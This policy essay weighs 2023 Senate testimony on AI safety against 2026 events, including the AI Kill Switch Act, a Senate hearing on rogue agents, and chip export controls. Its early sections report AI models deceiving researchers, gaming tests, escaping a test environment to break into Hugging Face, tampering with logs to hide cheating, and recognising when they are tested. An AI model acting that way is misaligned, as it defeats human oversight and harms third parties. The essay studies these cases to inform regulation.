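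Such systems, called agents, carry out tasks in many steps and can use other software along the way. *Agent Security RFI*, a paper on securing them, points out that one chatbot's output reaches another only if a person copies and pastes it. That person is a human in the loop, though nobody designed the arrangement as a safeguard. Agents can pass their outputs directly to one another, including to agents that belong to other organizations. An organization that connects its agent to someone else's still makes a choice, as Dally's argument requires, but it may not know what the second agent can reach.

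### The models of 2026

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra gave Dally's view some support. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. People noticed the problem and decided not to give the model to the public. However, the decision was OpenAI's own and came shortly before a release planned for October. A company with lower standards or less thorough tests might have released a similar model.

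An incident two months earlier is much harder to reconcile with Dally's statement that an AI system "resides exactly where we put it". During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. Liu reports that, by Painter's account, the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs.

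People had built the test environment and left a way out of it, so a defender of Dally could say that humans were still responsible for the connection. But nobody at OpenAI had decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face. If "the power we give them" includes access that people leave open by mistake, Dally's argument is true of almost any accident and offers little reassurance.

The incident also exposes a weakness in Smith's analogies, since a broken elevator cable does not tamper with the brake. A brake for AI has to work even when the system produces misleading records of its own behavior, so it should rely as much as possible on independent measurements. Power grids have these, because meters can show the load on a line whatever the AI system reports. Such measurements are harder to find for an agent that writes software. Smith's criteria also would not have covered OpenAI's agents,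 because the agents were not controlling physical infrastructure.

Human oversight can also fail after people notice a problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley opened an investigation in September and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because it had not acted more drastically once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. This is an accusation from a senator who wants stricter rules, and he complained that OpenAI had redacted important parts of its findings. If he is right, OpenAI had humans in the loop who could see the problem, but it did not do enough about it.

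In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, had internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Models that are hard to control are not necessarily uncontrollable, and the companies were still deciding whether to release them. But three years after Dally's testimony, the developers were treating loss of control as a practical engineering problem.

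### The AI Kill Switch Act

Days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The companies would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

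The department could also order a company to act, up to a full shutdown, once it determined that an incident had occurred, even if there had been no catastrophe. Incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

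The bill overlaps with Smith's four duties less than its name suggests. Both would have regulators define which systems are covered, but Smith started from what a system controls, while the bill applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. The bill would therefore exclude a cheap, specialized model that runs a regional grid but could cover a popular chatbot that controls no infrastructure. The department would update these definitions every year, so they could change faster than the computing threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which only Congress could revise.

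Smith proposed that developers be able to detect that a model needs to be stopped and to stop it, but the bill requires only the ability to stop it. An ordinary utility that uses someone else's model would not have to hold drills or prove that its staff could take over, and the bill does not require licensed data centers.

The bill does improve on Smith's proposal where shutdown would do harm. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, as well as switching to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Switching to a backup or earlier version would give the grid the replacement missing from Smith's proposal, but the bill doesn't require the department to mandate this measure.

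The bill also has a gap in its definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began as a test. The department could argue that agents attacking an outside company were no longer in a test, since the bill defines red teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack was still part of a test. Congress could close the gap by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

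A shutdown duty, like licensing, is weak for open models because it cannot reach copies that others have already downloaded. On this point, the bill only lets the department consider how a company distributes its models. Lieu was more concerned about the closed models behind the recent hacks. In August he was still urging Congress to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

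### The September 2026 hearing on rogue agents

Hawley returned to the subject on September 30, 2026, as chairman of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Painter, Gaudette, two other AI safety specialists and a law professor as witnesses. Nobody from an AI company testified. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, and OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

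LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them. The panel included no developers, so this agreement shows less than it would have at a hearing like the one in 2023. But the witnesses gave specific reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said that models increasingly recognize when developers are testing them, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

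Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems might communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he answered. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in partly non-English text that they could not fully understand. This affects the core of Dally's proposal, because a person who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning can approve or reject its output but may not know why it is dangerous. Hobbhahn thought training other models to translate would be "very brittle". He wanted developers to keep their models' reasoning readable and to give independent evaluators the same access as employees throughout development.

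Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, worried about a longer chain, with "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". People would still have chosen to start the chain, but after a few rounds they would no longer make most of the choices about training and connections, so the third step of Dally's argument would fail. Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they used for research into controlling AI.

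Hawley concentrated on who should pay, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This fits Dally's position. Dally had written that everyone who makes, uses or sells AI products "is responsible for their conduct", and if people do decide how much power AI has, it is reasonable to hold them liable for deciding badly.

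Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further and recommended strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would matter most for failures that nobody noticed. To prove that a utility or developer was reckless, a victim would generally need evidence that it ignored a serious risk, and an agent that interferes with logs may destroy that evidence.

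Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about losing ground to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Joni Ernst said. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would allow rogue agents in its own economy. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. AI executives had signed another set at the White House the day before the hearing, and President Trump called those commitments "morally binding".

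## Control over chips and data centers

A lawsuit or shutdown order in the United States has little effect on a developer in China. Export controls can still reach that developer, because training a frontier model takes a data center full of specialized chips, even though the finished model may fit on a USB drive. According to Dally's written statement, two Nvidia GPUs were enough in 2012 to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that set off a wave of AI research. GPT-3 ran on thousands of GPUs.

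In October 2022, 11 months before the hearing, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of some high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. Blumenthal called this a first step. The framework would have extended such limits to AI models and to more countries.

### Licensed data centers and KY3C

In his written testimony, Smith called the cloud infrastructure for highly capable models "a key control point" and wanted its operators to be licensed. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, know its customers, and be able to apply a safety brake to AI systems that run critical infrastructure.

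He combined this license with a set of duties that he called KY3C, for "know your customer, cloud, and content":

- **Customer.** Banks must establish who their clients are so that they do not unwittingly help launder money. Cloud operators would do the same for customers who use a highly capable model, at least for high-risk or sensitive purposes. Some developers and application providers might have to check their customers too.
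- **Cloud.** Developers of highly capable models would have to run them in licensed data centers, so that attackers could not corrupt a model through a badly protected cloud.
- **Content.** Deployers would label or watermark images and audiovisual material that AI had produced or altered, at least where deception could do significant harm.

The customer check matters most for export controls. Blumenthal pointed out that most AI companies rent their computing power, so a company barred from buying American chips could rent them instead. He said that anyone who leases out a supercomputer needs to make sure the customer isn't the People's Liberation Army.

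The banking comparison has limits. A cloud operator can learn a customer's name and how much computing it uses without knowing what the customer is doing, and a front company may have valid papers. Inspecting customers' work more closely would catch more abuse but reduce their privacy. Smith acknowledged that Congress would have to balance security against privacy and free expression, but he did not say how much an operator should inspect.

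Microsoft would have borne some of the cost of these rules but could also have gained from them. It already had the staff and security systems that a license would require, while a small cloud company might not. The "know your cloud" duty would also have required every developer of a highly capable model to use a licensed provider, and Microsoft would almost certainly have been one.

### Exporting chips with conditions

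Smith told the senators that the United States led in three technologies: chips from companies like Nvidia, cloud infrastructure from companies like Microsoft, and foundation models from companies like OpenAI. He wanted export controls that would weave "those three things together".

He asked the senators to set China aside and imagine a country about which Washington had "some qualms" but where it still wanted American technology to be present. The government might let Nvidia export chips there for use in a trusted, licensed company's data center. The model would run securely in that data center, the company would know its customers, and guardrails would put certain uses off limits.

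Suppose this country's tax office wants to use AI to process returns, and its police want to use it to identify protesters. If Nvidia sold the chips to the government, both could use them, and Washington could not take them back. Under Smith's arrangement, the operator could serve the tax office and refuse the police. It could also cut off the tax office if officials there shared access with the police.

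The arrangement depends on the operator, which would lose revenue whenever it refused a customer. The data center would also be in a foreign country, where the local government could pressure its staff or seize the equipment. The U.S. government would need a way to inspect the site and confirm that the chips were still there.

### Dally on the chokepoint

Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology. The United States cooperates with adversaries on nuclear safety but restricts sales of "chokepoint technologies" for enrichment. He asked how Congress should draw the line for AI hardware.

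Dally objected to the comparison because "there really isn't a chokepoint", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He argued in four steps:

1. Other American companies, and companies in Asia and Europe, also make chips that can do AI.
2. Customers who cannot get chips from Nvidia will buy them elsewhere.
3. Software is what makes a chip useful, and programmers will write it for whichever chips become standard.
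4. Those chips will then dominate, and leadership will pass to the country that makes them. Dally used Singapore as an arbitrary example.

Dally did not reject all controls. He wanted to balance national security and the risk of abuse against the American lead, and he had told Senator Blackburn that companies must be very careful about whom they sell to. He went further in his written statement, saying that "no nation, and certainly no company" controls a chokepoint for AI development. He concluded that safe AI requires cooperation from every major power.

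The third step is the strongest, because Nvidia's rise illustrates it. In 2006 the company released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs, and by 2023 CUDA had more than 300 software libraries and over four million developers. But this history weakens the second step. A customer who leaves Nvidia also leaves most of that software behind, so switching is slow and expensive. Dally conceded that American chips might be the most efficient and the easiest to use. Export controls can still hold back a country that has other suppliers if those suppliers are worse or cannot make enough chips.

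Blumenthal's nuclear comparison has another weakness. Few organizations have reason to buy enrichment equipment, but tens of thousands of ordinary companies use Nvidia's GPUs, so dangerous buyers are harder to identify. Still, only a few companies can make advanced chips, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains, and the chips depend on specialized memory that is also scarce.

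Nvidia had an obvious interest in Dally's argument, since it could lose a sale each time an export license was refused. Microsoft rented out chips and did not depend on selling them abroad. Smith replied that companies and countries need to be clear about how they want their technology used. He did not want to look back in retirement and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it otherwise. He called refusing to help people abuse others' rights "the best reason in the world to lose some business".

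Smith's reply is a good reason for a company not to take part in abuse, but it does not refute Dally's prediction. If a police force can buy an equally good system elsewhere, the people it watches are no safer after Microsoft refuses to sell it one. Hartzog sided with Smith and added that "we don't win the race to violate human rights".

### Microsoft in China

Hawley had already questioned whether Microsoft lived up to such principles. He asked whether the company was too entwined with China, citing its research center in Beijing, another center in Shanghai and its cooperation with state-owned businesses. He also brought up MS-Celeb, a database of faces that Microsoft released in 2016 and later took down. Hawley said it contained 10 million faces, collected without consent, and that China had used it to train facial recognition systems.

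Smith said he was not familiar with that use of the database and offered to provide information. He thought China led in facial recognition because its 1.4 billion people and wide use of the technology gave it the most data. He confirmed that Microsoft had about 10,000 employees in China but denied Hawley's claim that they came from state-owned entities and returned to them. He said Microsoft did no quantum computing work there and tightly limited facial recognition.

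Smith said China supplied only 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Hawley replied that the company could then afford to leave. Smith gave the example of General Motors, which sells cars in China and has to store its data somewhere. He said an American data center would protect its trade secrets better than a Chinese one. Hawley answered that he wanted General Motors to make its cars in the United States, and that Microsoft was doing far more in China than protecting data.

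Smith argued that if Microsoft leaves, a Chinese company will provide the service, which resembles the argument he would soon reject from Dally. But Smith was talking here about protecting a customer, while his later point was about refusing to help an abuser. That distinction justifies the data centers better than it justifies the research centers, which were Hawley's main concern.

### Huawei and the supply of Chinese chips

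Dally was right that China would find other chips. By early 2025, Huawei's cloud business was offering models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips. This shows that Chinese chips can run a commercial model, but not that China has enough of them to train the largest models.

Smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still cannot get everything they need at home. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Buyers would have little reason to take that risk if equivalent Chinese chips were easy to get. Several large Chinese internet companies also obtained older Nvidia chips in 2026, although Huawei's were available. This evidence doesn't show how far Chinese supply falls short, but it counts against the idea that refused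 customers can simply buy elsewhere.

Export controls may also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. In an opinion article for investors, *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls create a market for Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon. This is plausible and close to Dally's reasoning, since customers who cannot buy from Nvidia give its rivals revenue, and their programmers improve the software for rival chips. It is much harder to establish how far China's chip industry would have come without the controls, because Beijing had its own reasons to reduce its dependence on the United States.

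Controls can slow China's AI developers while strengthening its chipmakers. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will value the delay more, but those who expect decades of competition have more reason to worry about the chip industry China builds in the meantime.

### Chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits on exports to China, and it reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds.

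A January 2026 Commerce Department rule lets officials review applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips pass through the United States, where importers pay a 25 percent tariff, before going to China. The deal did not include Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

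Dally's argument did not account for Beijing's later decision to restrict imports that Washington allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that US officials had approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Looser American controls therefore may not win back the market that Dally feared losing.

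In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was moving toward stricter rules through the defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). That month Beijing objected to a plan to add three export control measures to the bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply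 chains*).

House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, who describes the measures as follows:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.
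- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

On December 4 the bill was still awaiting release and passage.

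The MATCH Act comes closest to targeting a real chokepoint. Dally talked about chipmakers, but they depend on an even smaller group of companies that make the chipmaking machines. The bill also supports part of his argument, since the United States does not control those machines alone and needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation. That cooperation will be expensive, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

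The limits on remote use address the gap that Blumenthal noticed in 2023. The administration had already acted on it with a rule described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, but an act of Congress would be harder for a later administration to undo. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had also proposed a rule closer to Smith's customer check. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models that could aid malicious cyber activity. Neither measure amounts to the general license for AI data centers that Smith wanted.

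### Nvidia and chip tracking

Nvidia long resisted controls built into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a hidden way to disable a chip. He accepted optional software that the chip's owner controls. Nvidia also lobbied that year, with White House support, to remove another export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill.

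On November 30, 2026, Nvidia moved some way toward its critics by announcing that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The software already tracks more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to the technology commentator Nick Patience. The new policy does not contradict Reber's objection to kill switches, because tracking a chip is different from disabling it.

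The change came as lawmakers investigated Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Senators questioned Huang about those sales and about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Patience notes that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's own no-sell list. This matters because customer checks do little good if the people who approve sales do not know the results.

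The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory, though perhaps not a strict one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", and periodic audits could satisfy the requirement. Rehman, who writes as a non-expert, objects that smugglers can prepare for inspections they know about in advance, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Location software cannot identify who is using a chip remotely, so a processor could stay where Nvidia delivered it and still do all its work for a customer in China.
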